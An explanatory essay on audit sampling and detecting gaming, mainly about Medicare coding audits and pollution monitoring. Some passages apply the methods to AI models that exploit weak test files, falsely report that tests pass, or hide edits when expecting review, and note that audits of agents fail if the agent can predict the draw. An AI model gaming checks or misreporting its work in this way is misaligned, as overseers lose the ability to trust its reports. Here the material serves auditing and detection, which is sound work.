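Reviewing several records from the same source is often cheaper than reviewing the same number from different sources. Once a coder has opened a patient's chart, checking a second diagnosis takes little extra time. But records from one source tend to resemble each other, so each additional one adds less information. The *design effect* measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

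Here *m* is the number of records from each source and *r* is the correlation between records from the same source, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Dividing the total number of records by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent records that would carry about the same information. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the idea to Kish's 1965 work on surveys.

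In the training experiments of Li and colleagues, the model wrote sixteen answers to each problem. If the correlation between answers to the same problem were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5, and the sixteen answers would carry about as much information as two independent ones (16 ÷ 8.5 = 1.9). An auditor who wanted the equivalent of 299 independent answers would need about 2,540 answers from 159 problems, or one answer from each of 299 problems. Sampling more answers per problem soon adds little, because the effective number per problem can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is 2.

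*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 outputs per prompt and found a correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 outputs were worth about 407 independent ones. Correlations are higher when a model repeats a judgement. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same item ten times. On one benchmark the correlations ran from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Asking one AI reviewer to read a record again is therefore a poor substitute for asking a different one.

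The correlation also depends on what is being measured. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes a set of 1,000 rows of document data that gave as much information as about 217 independent observations for estimating the median, but 621 for the 95th percentile. For an audit, the relevant correlation is between the yes-or-no findings, not between the outputs' scores. Hacks could easily be highly correlated, because if a problem's test file has a weakness that the model can exploit, most of the sixteen answers may exploit it.

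CMS tells contractors that correlation between claims from the same place or provider does not make the draws dependent, because drawing one claim does not affect which others the computer draws. That is correct when the contractor draws claims one at a time from the whole list. Correlation becomes a problem when an auditor draws whole clusters, such as patients or prompts, and counts their contents as separate draws. An auditor who draws patients can avoid this by treating each patient's total overpayment as a single finding.

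### Random and targeted draws

In the example with two strata, an auditor who read 100 charts with suspicious diagnoses would find about 75 errors, compared with about 12 in a plain random sample of 100. But the auditor would learn nothing about the other 9,000 diagnoses, which contain 450 of the 1,200 errors.

Records can have different chances of selection, because the auditor can correct for this by dividing each finding by its record's chance. CMS requires only that every unit's chance of selection be known and above zero. A computer could score each record for risk and give the riskiest a 20 percent chance of review and the safest 0.5 percent, and the weighted findings would still estimate the total. But if an investigator pulls the files that look odd, nobody can say what chance an ordinary file had, so the auditor can't weight the findings.

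Medicare's contractors select providers based on suspected payment errors, then sample each provider's claims at random. Under CMS's *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019), a contractor may extrapolate only after finding a "sustained or high level of payment error" or after education has failed to fix the problem. Evidence of a high error level can be an error rate of 50 percent or more in an earlier review, or a tip from an employee. The sample gives a fair estimate for that provider but a very bad one for doctors in general, because the provider was selected for suspected errors.

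Another weakness of targeting is that the audited party can learn the rule. If every audit targets stroke diagnoses with no hospital record, an insurer that wants to inflate its risk scores will choose another diagnosis. A small random sample alongside the targeted one gives the auditor some chance of noticing the change.

### When the schedule is public

Telling people where the checks will be sometimes makes sense. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, worked out when the police should announce where they are. Suppose a 100-mile road has ten patrols, each covering one mile, and speeding is worth $5 a mile to a driver.

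- With a fine of $100 and hidden patrols, each mile of speeding costs $10 on average and nobody speeds. If the police announce their positions, drivers slow down for ten miles and speed on the other 90.
- With a fine of $30 and hidden patrols, each mile costs only $3 and everybody speeds everywhere. Announcing the positions at least protects ten miles.

Hidden, dispersed checks work better when the expected penalty is large enough to deter, and concentrated, announced checks work better when it isn't. Real drivers differ in how much they gain from speeding, so the switch between the two would be less abrupt. Lazear was mainly interested in school tests, where the same reasoning favours telling pupils who find learning hard exactly what the test will cover, and setting a vaguer standard for abler pupils.

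With the $30 fine, the police could take a middle course and announce that all ten patrols are somewhere on a particular 50-mile stretch. The chance of meeting a patrol on any given mile of it is then 20 percent, the expected fine is $6, and drivers slow down for 50 miles instead of ten. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) showed in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* that bursts of intense policing at randomly chosen times or places can be part of the best strategy, and found support for the theory in Belgian police data on speeding.

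These models are about deterrence. Measuring the error rate as well is harder. Suppose Medicare charged only for the errors it found and announced in advance which 100 of the insurer's diagnoses it would read. The insurer would make sure those 100 were supported, which is more than a secret 1 percent audit with no extrapolation would achieve. But the measured error rate would be zero, even though 12 percent of the other 9,900 diagnoses still lacked support.

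American air pollution rules created almost exactly this situation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judges whether counties meet its limits on fine particles in the air, and many monitoring sites need to sample only one day in six. Running a site that way cost about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling. The EPA publishes the sampling calendar before each year begins. It chose a fixed cycle over random days to save on administration.

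In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used daily NASA satellite measurements of how much sunlight the particles block to compare monitored and unmonitored days. Across 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013, pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days. It was flat across the five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the sixth, when monitoring took place. A six-day cycle doesn't line up with the week, so weekend traffic can't explain the pattern.

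The gap appeared only where someone had a reason to create it. Zou found none around sites that sampled every day, and none around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a site was retired from the EPA's network, the gap there closed because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and barely changed on the others. This suggests that people had been cutting emissions on monitored days rather than moving them to other days.

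The average gap of 1.6 percent is small, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. But the gap exceeded 7 percent when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit, and it disappeared when the air had been clean. Zou also looked at 6,232 public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. Local governments were about 10 percent more likely to issue one on a monitored day, which suggests that officials, as well as factories, responded to the monitoring schedule. Zou estimates that the schedule influenced only about 100 of the warnings.

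Sampling one day in three seemed to help a lot. The gap at those sites was below 0.3 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero, though Zou still found a response at sites far from any daily monitor. The satellite has limits as a strong check because it measures the whole column of air above a 10-by-10-kilometre area at about 10:30 in the morning, while the monitors sample air near the ground, usually over 24 hours. These differences make the exact percentages uncertain for ground-level air, but they can't easily explain a dip every sixth day.

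Local agencies that run their own pollution monitors can also switch them off. Mu, Rubin and Zou found in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* that one monitor in Jersey City took 33 percent fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. An auditor who skips missing records rewards this behaviour. Medicare's contractors instead count a claim as an overpayment if the provider doesn't supply the records for it.

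### Fixing the record before the draw

A little arithmetic shows why a larger sample can't rescue a predictable audit. Suppose the audited party commits violations at rate *u* in records that it expects to go unaudited and at rate *v* in those that it expects the auditor to read, and suppose it always guesses correctly. If the audit rate is *a*, then:

true rate = a × v + (1 − a) × u

rate in the audited sample = v

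The audit understates the error rate by (1 − a)(u − v), where a is the share of diagnoses audited, u is the error rate among unaudited diagnoses and v is the rate among audited ones. Suppose the insurer with 10,000 diagnoses has an audit rate of 1 percent, with u at 12 percent and v at 2 percent. The 100 audited diagnoses contain 2 errors and the other 9,900 contain 1,188, so the true error rate is 11.9 percent. The auditor reports 2 percent and charges the insurer $400,000 for errors worth $2.38 million.

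If the auditor reads 1,000 charts instead, the sample still shows 2 percent, while the true rate is 11 percent. The margin of error is now less than one point, so the auditor is more confident in the wrong number. Weighting doesn't help, because it assumes that the audited records represent the unaudited ones. If v is zero, a sample of any size will be clean, and the rule of three will give a falsely low upper limit.

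The same formula applies to Zou's result. One day in six was monitored and pollution was 1.6 percent higher on the other days, so readings from monitored days alone understate the average by about five-sixths of 1.6 percent, or 1.3 percent. When the gap is 7 percent, they understate it by nearly 6 percent.

Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) prove in *Blindfold* that the same condition applies to AI agents. A sampled audit gives an unbiased violation rate only if the draw is independent of everything the agent observes before it commits to an action.

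The safest order is to close the record, list the items in it, and then draw the sample. Choosing every fiftieth claim from a random starting point is harmless if the provider has already submitted all the claims, but it would be a mistake if the claims were not yet written and the provider knew where the count began. For a model's finished work, the auditor can store the outputs and logs, then draw from them.

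In health care, a provider can still change the notes supporting a claim after the claim has been paid. Medicare's contractors sample paid claims, but they usually give the provider notice and 30 days to produce the notes. The government alleged that Kaiser added diagnoses to notes months after the visit, so 30 days is long enough for a provider to alter them. CMS allows a contractor to request half of the records in advance and the other half on arriving at the provider's office. If the contractor splits the list at random, a much lower error rate in the half requested in advance would suggest that someone had altered those records.

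A sample can be kept secret before the draw and still be checked afterwards. CMS requires contractors to keep the list, the name of the software and the *seed*, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, so that anyone who disputes the sample can repeat the draw. Someone who had the list and the seed beforehand could work out the whole sample, so the auditor should pick the seed after the record closes. The audit rate and the penalty can be public from the start, and they need to be public to work as a deterrent.

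The timing of audits can also be predictable. If an auditor never audits the same insurer two years in a row, every insurer audited this year can tell that it won't be audited next year. Including every insurer in each year's draw avoids this, though it sometimes means auditing one insurer twice while another waits.

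## Telling systematic gaming from honest error

In the insurer example, reviewers found no support for 12 of the 100 diagnoses they read. Either careless coding or deliberate inflation could produce that error rate, and skilful gaming might produce a lower one. To tell gaming from honest error, the auditor has to look at how the errors are distributed and then rule out innocent explanations for the pattern.

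### Direction

Suppose an auditor compares an insurer's submissions with its patients' charts and finds 40 discrepancies. Some raise the insurer's payment and some lower it. If mistakes are equally likely to go either way, each one is like a coin toss, and the *sign test* gives the chance of a split at least this lopsided:

chance of k or more favourable out of n = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] ÷ 2^n

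Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion. If 34 of the 40 favour the insurer, the sum is about 4.6 million, so symmetric error would produce 34 or more about 4 times in a million.

The formula assumes the mistakes are independent. If a coder misreads one rule and applies it to five charts, that is one mistake, not five. If all 40 discrepancies came in batches of five, there would be only eight independent mistakes, and at least seven of the eight would favour the insurer 3.5 percent of the time by chance.

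The auditor also has to look for errors in both directions. A reviewer who opens charts only to check reported diagnoses will find the unsupported ones and rarely notice the missing ones. In preliminary results cited by MedPAC, 71 of 90 RADV audits from 2011 to 2013 found net overpayments. These audits started from diagnoses that insurers had reported, so they had many more chances to find errors in the insurers' favour. Honest error could therefore produce this split, even though coin tosses would almost never be that uneven.

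Even a fair two-way review can find that most errors favour the insurer when nobody has lied. Suppose coders make 68 honest mistakes, adding 34 diagnoses that patients don't have and missing 34 that they do. The insurer then pays for a second reading of the charts, looking only for missed diagnoses, and correctly adds 28. That leaves 34 errors in its favour and 6 against, the same 34 out of 40 as in the example. The record now has fewer errors, but the total number of diagnoses, which was right before the second reading, is 28 too high. The sign test rules out symmetric error, but one-sided effort is enough to explain the imbalance without any lying.

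### Concentration

Honest mistakes should depend on how hard a chart is to read, not on what the diagnosis pays. According to MedPAC, the 20 most common groups of conditions in Medicare Advantage each pay roughly $1,000 to $5,500 per year. Suppose an auditor checks 200 diagnoses from the low end of that range and 200 from the high end, and finds 10 unsupported in the first set and 30 in the second. If the true error rates were equal, a difference that large would appear in about one in a thousand audits.

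But serious conditions may be harder to document. One way to check is to compare the same conditions in traditional Medicare, where most doctors gain little from recording a diagnosis, as MedPAC did for diabetes. Insurers reported diabetes without complications less often than traditional Medicare did, and diabetes with complications far more often. The contracts with the highest overall coding reported acute complications twice as often as traditional Medicare did for similar patients. If diabetes charts were just hard to read, that would not easily explain why the errors moved patients toward more severe diagnoses.

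The size of the payment is only half of what matters. Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Feature Selection*, model an organization that can shift a reported feature by an amount *a*. Each unit of shift earns θ, and the total cost of shifting rises with the square of the amount. In the simplest version, with one feature, the organization maximises:

θa − ½ha²

The best amount to shift a feature is a = θ ÷ h, where θ is the payment for the feature and *h* measures how hard it is to manipulate. If a $4,000 diagnosis is four times as hard to inflate as a $1,500 one, the $1,500 diagnosis will shift more. An auditor who plots errors against payment alone could therefore see no pattern in a heavily gamed record.

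Changes in payment offer a cleaner test. In 2024 Medicare began phasing in a new formula, V28, that dropped some conditions, including angina and protein-calorie malnutrition, and gave all three grades of diabetes the same weight. If reports of malnutrition fall after the diagnosis stops raising payments, and the patients haven't changed, the payment was influencing the reports. The insurer may only have stopped looking for malnutrition, but that would still be a response to the incentive.

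MedPAC calculated that insurers' 2024 scores were about 18 percent above those of similar traditional Medicare patients under the old formula and about 9 percent above under V28. The gap fell by 23.3 percentage points for organizations where it had been over 25 percent, and barely changed for those that had coded less than traditional Medicare. So about half of the overall gap came from the conditions that V28 removed or reweighted. This is weaker evidence of gaming than it looks, because Medicare chose those conditions partly because insurers reported them unusually often.

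### Bunching

Under many rules, payments depend on whether a number crosses a threshold. If people can adjust the number, more cases than expected will fall just on the side with the higher payment. Economists developed the *bunching estimator* to measure that excess in tax returns, where rates and credits change at particular incomes.

Take a hypothetical rule that pays an insurer extra for members with a body mass index (BMI) of 40 or more. The auditor estimates the excess as follows:

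1. Count the members at each BMI.
2. Set aside the counts close to the line, where nudging would show.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the remaining counts and extend it across the gap, to estimate what the counts would have been without the rule.
4. Subtract the estimate from the actual count on the paying side, and divide by the estimate.

| BMI | Count expected from the curve | Actual count | Difference |
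|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 39 | 350 | 240 | −110 |
| 40 | 300 | 410 | +110 |
| 41 | 250 | 250 | 0 |

There are 110 more members at 40 than the 300 the curve predicts, an excess of 37 percent. A count of 300 usually varies randomly by about 17 either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the excess. The shortfall at 39 matches the excess at 40, which suggests that some members' recorded numbers moved from 39 to 40. In real data the curve is less certain, so the auditor would repeat the calculation on resampled data and with different curves and windows to see how much the result changes.

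Records may also bunch at 40 because clerks favor round numbers or because doctors use the same cut-off for treatment. The auditor can check for both by looking for the same bunching among traditional Medicare patients, for whom crossing the line earns nothing, or at other round numbers such as 35. Careful measurement can also cause bunching if it is one-sided. A nurse who reweighs everyone at 39 and nobody at 40 will move some patients over the line without recording a false weight.

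In tax data, bunching can mean that people changed how much they earned or only what they reported. The economist Emmanuel Saez found in 2010 that self-employed Americans bunched at the income where a tax credit reached its maximum, but wage earners, whose employers also report their pay, did not. This suggests that the self-employed changed what they reported, although they can also adjust their hours more easily than wage earners can.

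### Divergence

If a record improves because the work improved, an independent measure should usually improve too. MedPAC describes research by Oseran and colleagues, who used medical records and laboratory results, adjusted for age and sex, and found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare. Kronick and colleagues looked at the diagnoses insurers submitted for payment and found obesity recorded 96 percent more often than in traditional Medicare, and moderate (stage 3) kidney disease 56 percent more often. The two studies used different data, so the comparison is rough. Oseran and colleagues also found that diabetes was more common in Medicare Advantage, so some of the insurers' extra diagnoses reflect extra illness.

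A study by Meyers and colleagues, also cited by MedPAC, followed patients whose doctors joined corporate primary care practices. The patients' risk scores were 25 percent higher after two years and 35 percent higher after five, but their use of care and their prescription-based risk scores did not rise to match. Newly ill patients would normally see doctors more and take more drugs, so this divergence is good evidence that health didn't worsen as fast as the scores suggest. But it is weak evidence that the new diagnoses were false, because prescriptions would also stay flat if the practices were recording old conditions that patients were already treating.

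### Trend

Gaming should grow with exposure to the incentive. This is hard to test in Medicare because people choose between private plans and the traditional programme, so a difference in scores might only reflect who joined.

Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, got around this by looking at everyone on Medicare in a county, whichever programme they were in. If people merely move between programmes, the county's average health stays the same. If private plans also score the same people higher, the average rises as more people join:

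county average = average under traditional coding + (share in private plans × coding gap)

If the gap is 0.06 and the share in private plans rises from 20 to 30 percent, the county's average score should rise by 0.006. Geruso and Layton estimated the gap from changes like this. They also used timing as a check. Diagnoses affect scores a year later, so growth in private enrolment should affect scores after a delay, while a sudden influx of older residents would affect them at once.

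Geruso and Layton estimated that people in private plans generate risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher than they would have in traditional Medicare. The gap was larger where insurers and medical practices were more closely integrated, which is consistent with the incentive reaching the person who writes the notes. Counties becoming sicker as private plans expanded could also explain the higher scores, but this would have to have happened in many counties and with the right delay. They count the whole difference between the two scores for the same person as upcoding, so their estimate includes real conditions that traditional Medicare would have left unrecorded.

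### MedPAC's estimate and the dispute over it

MedPAC compares the two programmes nationally with a method that Kronick and Chua developed. It assumes that groups with the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and nursing-home status are, on average, equally ill:

coding gap = (private ÷ traditional average risk score) ÷ (private ÷ traditional average demographic score)

In 2024, among people with enough history for diagnoses to count, the average risk score was 1.186 in private plans and 1.028 in traditional Medicare, a ratio of about 1.153. Scores based only on demographics were almost identical, at 1.004 and 1.005. Dividing the first ratio by the ratio of the demographic scores gives a gap of 15.4 percent. New enrollees have no diagnosis-based score, so MedPAC counts their gap as zero, which lowers the average to 14.7 percent. Patients with kidney failure have their own formula, and adding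 them brings the figure to about 14 percent.

MedPAC projects a gap of 10 percent for 2026, which the legally required cut of at least 5.9 percent in private plans' scores reduces to 4 percent. The gap before the cut was 17 percent in 2023 and has fallen since then mainly because of V28. Under the old formula, it still grew by 0.7 percentage points between 2023 and 2024. Fiedler (2026), in *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice*, also notes that the gap has tended to grow when policy stays the same.

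Buck cited an estimate by Medicare agency leaders of 1.5 to 2 percent, which is far below MedPAC's 10 percent and about half of the 4 percent left after the cut. AHIP's *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025) argues that the agency also rejected MedPAC's estimates by keeping the cut at the legal minimum. That choice is weak evidence about the size of the gap, because the agency has applied the minimum every year since 2014, whatever the estimates showed.

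A better objection is that members of private plans might really be sicker than their demographics would predict. MedPAC reports conflicting evidence. The health-data company Inovalon found that people joining private plans had more disease beforehand, while earlier work, including some by Inovalon's researchers, found they had less. Newhouse and colleagues found that death rates in the first year of Medicare were 30 percent lower among people who went straight into private plans. If members are healthier, MedPAC's method understates the gap. Adding race and the original reason for Medicare eligibility to the model made little difference.

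Other methods also find large gaps. Jacobs and Layton followed people who switched from traditional Medicare to private plans and estimated a gap of 18.6 percent for 2021. Kronick and colleagues estimated 17.4 percent for the same year, but they made the same assumption about demographics as MedPAC, so their result is less of an independent check.

In March 2025 MedPAC projected a gap of 16.4 percent for that year, and a year later it lowered that projection to 12.5 percent. Actual V28 scores accounted for 1.8 points of the revision, slower growth for another 1.8 and a technical change for 0.3. A revision this large is a reason to treat the 2026 figure as provisional, but not to think the gap is near zero.

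The industry also complains that MedPAC ignores Medicare Advantage's value to members, in a statement quoted in Becker's *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service*. Michael Chernew, a former MedPAC chair, and Paul Masi answer a similar complaint in the USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC findings versus the insurance industry*, which also calls the estimation "analytically challenging". MedPAC compares Medicare Advantage spending with what Medicare would have spent on the same people in the traditional programme. Extra benefits may make the additional spending worthwhile without reducing it.

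Poor recording in traditional Medicare also accounts for part of the gap. Enache and Rose (2026), in *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment*, estimate this under-recording from conditions that should persist. If only 85 percent of patients with a lasting condition have it recorded again the next year, about 15 percent of such diagnoses are missing. After allowing for the missing diagnoses, they compare how often and how early new ones appear in each programme. Their method recovered differences in upcoding from simulated records, and under-recording affected it less than it affected a measure similar to MedPAC's. They had to use simulations because researchers have no real records in which each case of upcoding is labelled.

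### Why removing unsupported codes can leave the gap

Medicare sets the payment for each diagnosis using the records and costs of patients in traditional Medicare. If those records are incomplete, even an insurer with accurate records will be overpaid. Suppose 20 of 100 traditional patients have a condition that adds $3,000 each to their costs, or $60,000 in all, but doctors record it for only 10. The other 10 are counted as not having the condition, so their extra costs raise the average for the 90 patients without a recorded diagnosis by $333. Medicare therefore pays $333 for every patient and another $2,667 for each recorded diagnosis.

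Now a private plan enrols 100 identical patients and records all 20 cases. It receives 100 × $333 plus 20 × $2,667, or about $86,700, for patients whose condition costs $60,000. An auditor could read every chart and find no case to remove.

This is why MedPAC treats coding intensity and RADV overpayments as different things. An unsupported diagnosis counts as an overpayment in an audit, even if such diagnoses are just as common in traditional Medicare and so add nothing to the coding gap. A supported diagnosis passes the audit but adds to the gap if doctors in traditional Medicare wouldn't have recorded it. Nobody knows how much the two overlap, but MedPAC attributes about half of the gap in 2023, or $34 billion in payments, to diagnoses found only in chart reviews or health risk assessments, and many of those could be supported by valid notes.

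An across-the-board cut applies to supported diagnoses, but it treats every insurer alike. Among the ten largest, coding in 2024 ranged from about 8 percent below traditional Medicare to about 20 percent above. MedPAC gives an example of two plans with the same members, quality rating and costs, where coding raises one plan's risk score to 1.03 while the other's stays at 0.97. The first gets $52 a month per member to spend on extra benefits, and the second gets $15. MedPAC would rather stop counting diagnoses found only in health risk assessments, use two years of records to fill gaps, and then adjust for any remaining difference.

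### What the patterns show about a model

The same tests work on a language model, and the auditor can also compare the model with earlier copies of itself, which is impossible with an insurer. A developer can save copies throughout training and give each one the same tasks. Suppose 21 of the 40 errors in the model's reports before training make its work look better than it was, and 34 of 40 do afterwards. Chance would produce a shift that large well under 1 percent of the time. The earlier copy matters because a model may have learned to sound optimistic from ordinary text, before anyone scored its reports.

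The developer can also train a second copy on the same tasks with a reward that doesn't depend on what the report claims. If false claims of success grow with training only in the copy that earns points for them, the reward is the likely cause. In that case, false claims should also be most common on tasks where they raise the score. Bunching, which researchers have found in a trained model, can also point to gaming, as can a score that rises while hidden tests show no improvement. If another model assigns the score, the reports may drift toward whatever that model scores highly.

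Results like these can show that training moved the model towards scoring well and away from doing the work, but not that the model intended to deceive anyone. Training reinforces whatever scored well, so a model could learn to write "all tests pass" after every piece of code without representing the test, the auditor or the difference between true and false reports. Another model might produce the same reports because it had worked out what the auditor checks. To tell the two models apart, the developer would need other evidence, such as whether the model hides its edits only when it has reason to expect a review.

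The difference between gaming and honest error matters in court because a company is liable under the False Claims Act only if it knew its claims were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. A developer can change the reward based on the pattern of errors alone.

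## Scaling the sample's findings up to the whole population

After reviewers have decided how much Medicare overpaid on each sampled claim, the auditor has to turn those amounts into a total. Medicare's contractors usually start by multiplying:

point estimate = average overpayment per sampled claim × number of claims in the population

The *point estimate* is what the earlier examples called the middle estimate. Suppose Medicare paid a provider $500 for each of 10,000 claims. Reviewers read 100 of them and find that Medicare should have paid nothing for 20. The overpayments in the sample total $10,000, or $100 per sampled claim. Multiplying $100 by all 10,000 claims gives a point estimate of $1 million.

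Because another sample could have given a different figure, contractors usually demand the *lower confidence limit*, a deliberately low estimate that the true total should exceed in a stated share of repeated samples:

lower limit = point estimate − t × N × (s ÷ √n) × √(1 − n ÷ N)

Here *N* is the number of claims in the population and *n* the number reviewed. The standard deviation *s* measures how much the sampled overpayments vary, and is $201 in the example. The last factor is a small adjustment for having reviewed part of the population. The multiplier *t* depends mainly on how cautious the auditor wants to be. CMS recommends a one-sided 90 percent limit, which the true total should exceed in 90 audits out of 100. For a sample of 100, *t* is then about 1.29. Some contractors have used the lower end of a two-sided 90 percent interval. That interval leaves out 5 percent at each end, so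 the true total should exceed its lower end in 95 audits out of 100, and *t* rises to about 1.66.

| Claims reviewed | Bad claims found | Point estimate | One-sided 90% limit | Lower end of two-sided 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | $1.0 million | $0.51 million | $0.37 million |
| 100 | 20 | $1.0 million | $0.74 million | $0.67 million |
| 1,000 | 200 | $1.0 million | $0.92 million | $0.90 million |

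The error rate is the same in every row, but smaller samples lead to smaller demands, so a small sample usually works against the auditor. In a case before the Medicare Appeals Council, the health department's last level of appeal, a contractor had read 90 of a doctor's 15,510 claims and found $5,851 in overpayments. Scaling that up to all the claims gives about $1.0 million, but the contractor used the two-sided interval and demanded $398,737.

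### When the limit is too high

The limit is meant to fall below the true total in 90 percent of repeated samples, a share called its *coverage*. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that averages from large samples follow a bell curve around the true average. With 30 or 100 claims, most of them either entirely right or entirely wrong, this is only roughly true, so actual coverage can differ from 90 percent. If it is 80 percent, the contractor overcharges twice as often as CMS intends.

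Whether coverage is too high or too low depends largely on the error rate. Suppose 20 percent of the provider's claims are bad, so it owes $1.0 million. A sample with too many bad claims has a higher average overpayment, but its overpayments also vary more, so the formula subtracts more when the estimate is too high. With samples of 30 claims, the one-sided limit exceeds $1.0 million only about 6 percent of the time.

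This reverses when the error rate is above 50 percent. A sample with a larger share of bad claims than the population is then more uniform, so the formula subtracts less. If 90 percent of the claims are bad and the provider owes $4.5 million, the limit exceeds that amount in about 18 percent of samples. If all 30 sampled claims are bad, s is zero and the contractor demands the full $5.0 million.

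High error rates are common in Medicare investigations because contractors pick providers they already suspect. In *Model-based stratification of payment populations in Medicare integrity investigations*, Edwards, Liu and Delage (2023) published 166 real audit samples containing 7,588 payments. Reviewers had judged more than 76 percent of the payments wholly or partly wrong, and in 24 of the samples every payment was entirely wrong. Nine-tenths of the samples had between 30 and 70 payments. The samples came from a single reviewer at the first level of appeal, and 91 percent involved home health agencies or hospices, so they may not represent other providers.

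Edwards and colleagues also tested the limit by simulation. They took a real provider's payments, marked a chosen share as entirely wrong, drew a sample, calculated the limit and compared it with the total of the payments they had marked wrong. They repeated this many times to estimate the coverage. With samples of 30, coverage reached or nearly reached 90 percent at every error rate for a hospice population with many small payments and a few large ones. Coverage fell below 90 percent once the error rate passed 60 percent for 249 power wheelchair claims, most of them near $4,000, and for a set of 570 hospice claims.

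*Confidence limits for estimates of totals from stratified samples* is more reassuring. In its simulations, coverage was reasonably close to the target, except when reviewers either allowed or denied everything in a sampling unit. But most of the payments that Edwards and colleagues collected fit that exception. Reviewers denied 69 percent of them almost entirely, allowed 24 percent almost entirely and split only about 7 percent.

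### Rare and very large errors

When errors are rare, the limit can instead be far too low. If 1 percent of the 10,000 claims are bad, the provider owes $50,000. But about three-quarters of samples of 100 will contain at most one bad claim, which makes the limit zero or less, and the contractor then recovers almost nothing.

A few large errors make the point estimate very unstable. Suppose that Medicare overpaid ten claims out of 10,000 by $50,000 each, for a total of $500,000, and paid the rest correctly. A sample of 100 claims will include none of the ten about 90 percent of the time. If it includes one, the point estimate is $5.0 million, ten times too high, while the lower limit is below zero. Edwards and colleagues describe a common remedy in which auditors review all of the claims with the largest payments and sample only the rest. This works if large overpayments come from large payments.

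### Bad lists and missing underpayments

The limit accounts only for chance variation in which claims are sampled. If a contractor samples from 10,000 paid claims but multiplies by 12,000, because the count still includes 2,000 unpaid ones, the point estimate rises from $1.0 million to $1.2 million and the limit rises with it. Duplicates in the list cause similar errors. HHS OIG's *Medicare Contractors Were Not Consistent in How They Reviewed Extrapolated Overpayments* (2020) found that one of the two contractors handling second-level appeals did not check for duplicates because it was using an outdated checklist.

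CMS requires contractors to count underpayments as negative overpayments. If reviewers also found that Medicare had underpaid five of the 100 claims by $200 each, the net overpayment would be $9,000 and the point estimate would drop to $900,000. Yet Edwards and colleagues found only one underpayment among 7,588 payments. Providers under suspicion may rarely underbill, but contractors can also exclude claims that Medicare refused to pay from the lists they sample, and a wrongly refused claim is underpaid by its full amount.

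### Other ways to estimate the total

A *ratio estimator* scales up the share of money in error instead of the average error per claim:

ratio estimate = (overpayments in sample ÷ payments in sample) × total payments

Suppose payments average $500 in the population but $600 in the sample, which contains $60,000 in payments and $10,000 in overpayments. Applying the sample's ratio of overpayments to payments to the provider's $5.0 million in payments gives $833,000. This method corrects for the unusually large payments in the sample. *Sample Design for Audit Populations* (2018) offers a criterion for choosing between it and simple multiplication.

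Ratio estimates are most precise when overpayments are roughly proportional to payments. In the data from Edwards and colleagues, this was true only of the samples in which every payment was wrong. *On stratified sampling and ratio estimation in medicare and medicaid benefit integrity* (2011) tested ratio estimation on three real payment populations. In all three, the coverage of the lower confidence limit fell far below 90 percent when reviewers denied a large share of claims.

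Sampling large and small payments separately can make the estimate more precise, but it can also make coverage much too low. When the error rate is high, the overpayments within a stratum of similar payments are nearly all the same size, with a few zeros, much like those for the wheelchairs. Edwards and colleagues tried several ways of drawing the strata on 104 populations where a plain random sample of 30 already worked. They tested each population with nine combinations of sample size and number of strata, for a total of 936 tests. To pass a test, a method needed coverage of at least 89 percent at all seven error rates. The well-known Dalenius-Hodges method passed 120 tests, and the best version of their own method passed 227. Another method passed 482 but usually recovered less money than a plain sample. In the tests they passed, most of the methods typically raised the share of the overpayment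 recovered by 4 to 6 percentage points. A contractor should therefore simulate a stratified design before using it.

The *minimum-sum method*, which Edwards and other colleagues published in 2003, uses the hypergeometric distribution instead of the bell curve. This distribution gives the exact chance of drawing any number of bad claims from a finite list. As the program file *R/minimum_sum_method.R* shows, the auditor first uses it to set a lower limit on the number of bad claims in the population. The auditor then takes the smallest total that this many errors could add up to.

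If all 30 sampled claims in the example are bad, the population very probably contains at least 9,260 bad claims. At $500 per claim, the limit is about $4.6 million rather than the full $5.0 million. When the true error rate is 90 percent, this limit is too high in about 4 percent of samples, compared with 18 percent for the standard formula. With 20 bad claims in a sample of 100, both methods give about $0.74 million. The minimum-sum method reduces the auditor's recovery more when payments vary widely, because it assumes that the unseen errors are small. Edwards and colleagues say that such methods guarantee at least 90 percent coverage as long as underpayments are rare and small.

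A *Bayesian model* combines the sample with a prior estimate of the error rate. This can make the estimate more stable when the sample is small, but the prior may affect the result more than the sample does. Suppose an auditor finds 6 bad claims in 30 and adds a prior based on the 76 percent error rate in those 166 samples, giving it the weight of ten claims. The estimated error rate rises from 20 to 34 percent, and the point estimate rises from $1.0 million to $1.7 million. The provider would pay the extra $0.7 million because of other providers' errors. A prior that favours no particular error rate avoids this, but the result differs little from the standard estimate.

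### When Medicare may extrapolate

Medicare's contractors may extrapolate only when a provider's error level is sustained or high, or when education has failed to correct it. Under Title 42 of the U.S. Code, no judge or appeals body can review a finding that the level was sustained or high. In 2023 CMS removed its example of a 50 percent error rate from the manual and now tells contractors to compare the provider with similar ones.

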